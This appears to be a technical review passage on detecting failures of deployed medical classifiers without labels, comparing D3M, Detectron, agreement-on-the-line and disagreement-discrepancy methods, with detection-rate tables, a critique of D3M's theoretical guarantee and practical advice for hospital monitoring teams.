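Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping the training data next to a deployed model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) address this in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* with a monitor called D3M. They train the network with a Bayesian last layer, which gives each input a distribution over logits. On each of many familiar batches, they draw several sets of logits, turn them into labels and record the highest rate of disagreement with the network's average prediction. After deployment, the monitor repeats this on each new batch without retraining, and raises an alarm if the highest rate exceeds a chosen percentile of the recorded rates.

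Only the last layer varies, so the drawn labels would mostly match the average prediction. To get more disagreement, Nguyen and colleagues raise the temperature and sample each label from the resulting probabilities. The disagreement they measure therefore partly reflects the network's ordinary uncertainty about each input, which would produce some disagreement even if every draw gave the same logits.

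| Batch size | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 38% |
| 20 | 45% | 93% | 25% |
| 50 | 74% | 99% | 69% |

These detection rates are for a 10% significance level. The study's figures for Detectron are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%, so the comparison favours D3M. Detection rates on the heart-disease data also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50.

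Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a shift that did little harm, which the Detectron experiments did not include. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on records from later half-years. The model's performance barely changed, and D3M raised few false alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added other age groups to the test data, performance fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the other methods.

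The theory behind D3M gives less assurance than these results. It assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, and it is meant to show that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a rise in error. The proof requires disagreement to rise by at least twice an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs. But no event's probability can change by more than that distance, so the condition can never hold when there is a shift. The guarantee of few false alarms covers shifts on which no accurate classifier could disagree more than before, but not every shift on which the deployed model stays accurate.

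### What a monitoring team could rely on

| Method | What it needs besides new unlabelled data | What must be true of the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | Two networks | Vote shares match the frequencies of the classes |
| Agreement-on-the-line | Several networks and labelled familiar data | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |
| Disagreement discrepancy | Labelled familiar data and a new critic | The critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels |
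| Detectron | Training data and new classifiers for each batch | Harm makes disagreement easier to learn |
| D3M | A Bayesian last layer and stored disagreement rates | Harm increases disagreement between draws |

Detectron has the strongest evidence as an early alarm, at least where the hospital can keep its training data and has enough computing power. With one test a day, a 5% false-alarm rate still means about 18 false alarms a year. Once many scans are available, agreement-on-the-line gives a more useful estimate of accuracy if the networks differ enough. If overestimating accuracy would be dangerous, the critic's upper limit on error is the safer choice, although it may be too high to guide a decision.

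None of these methods can detect a change in the correct diagnosis for scans that look the same as before, for instance after the diagnostic criteria are revised, but a small labelled sample can. With 100 randomly chosen new scans and a true accuracy of 89%, the estimate would typically be off by about 2.5 points, which is within the range of ALine-D's average errors on the datasets where agreement follows a clear line. Methods without labels are most valuable when labels arrive late, as they do for a model that predicts whether a patient will die within two weeks. Where a radiologist can supply labels sooner, an alarm is a good reason to ask for them, but the hospital should also label a few scans regularly, because an error that every network shares may never trigger an alarm.
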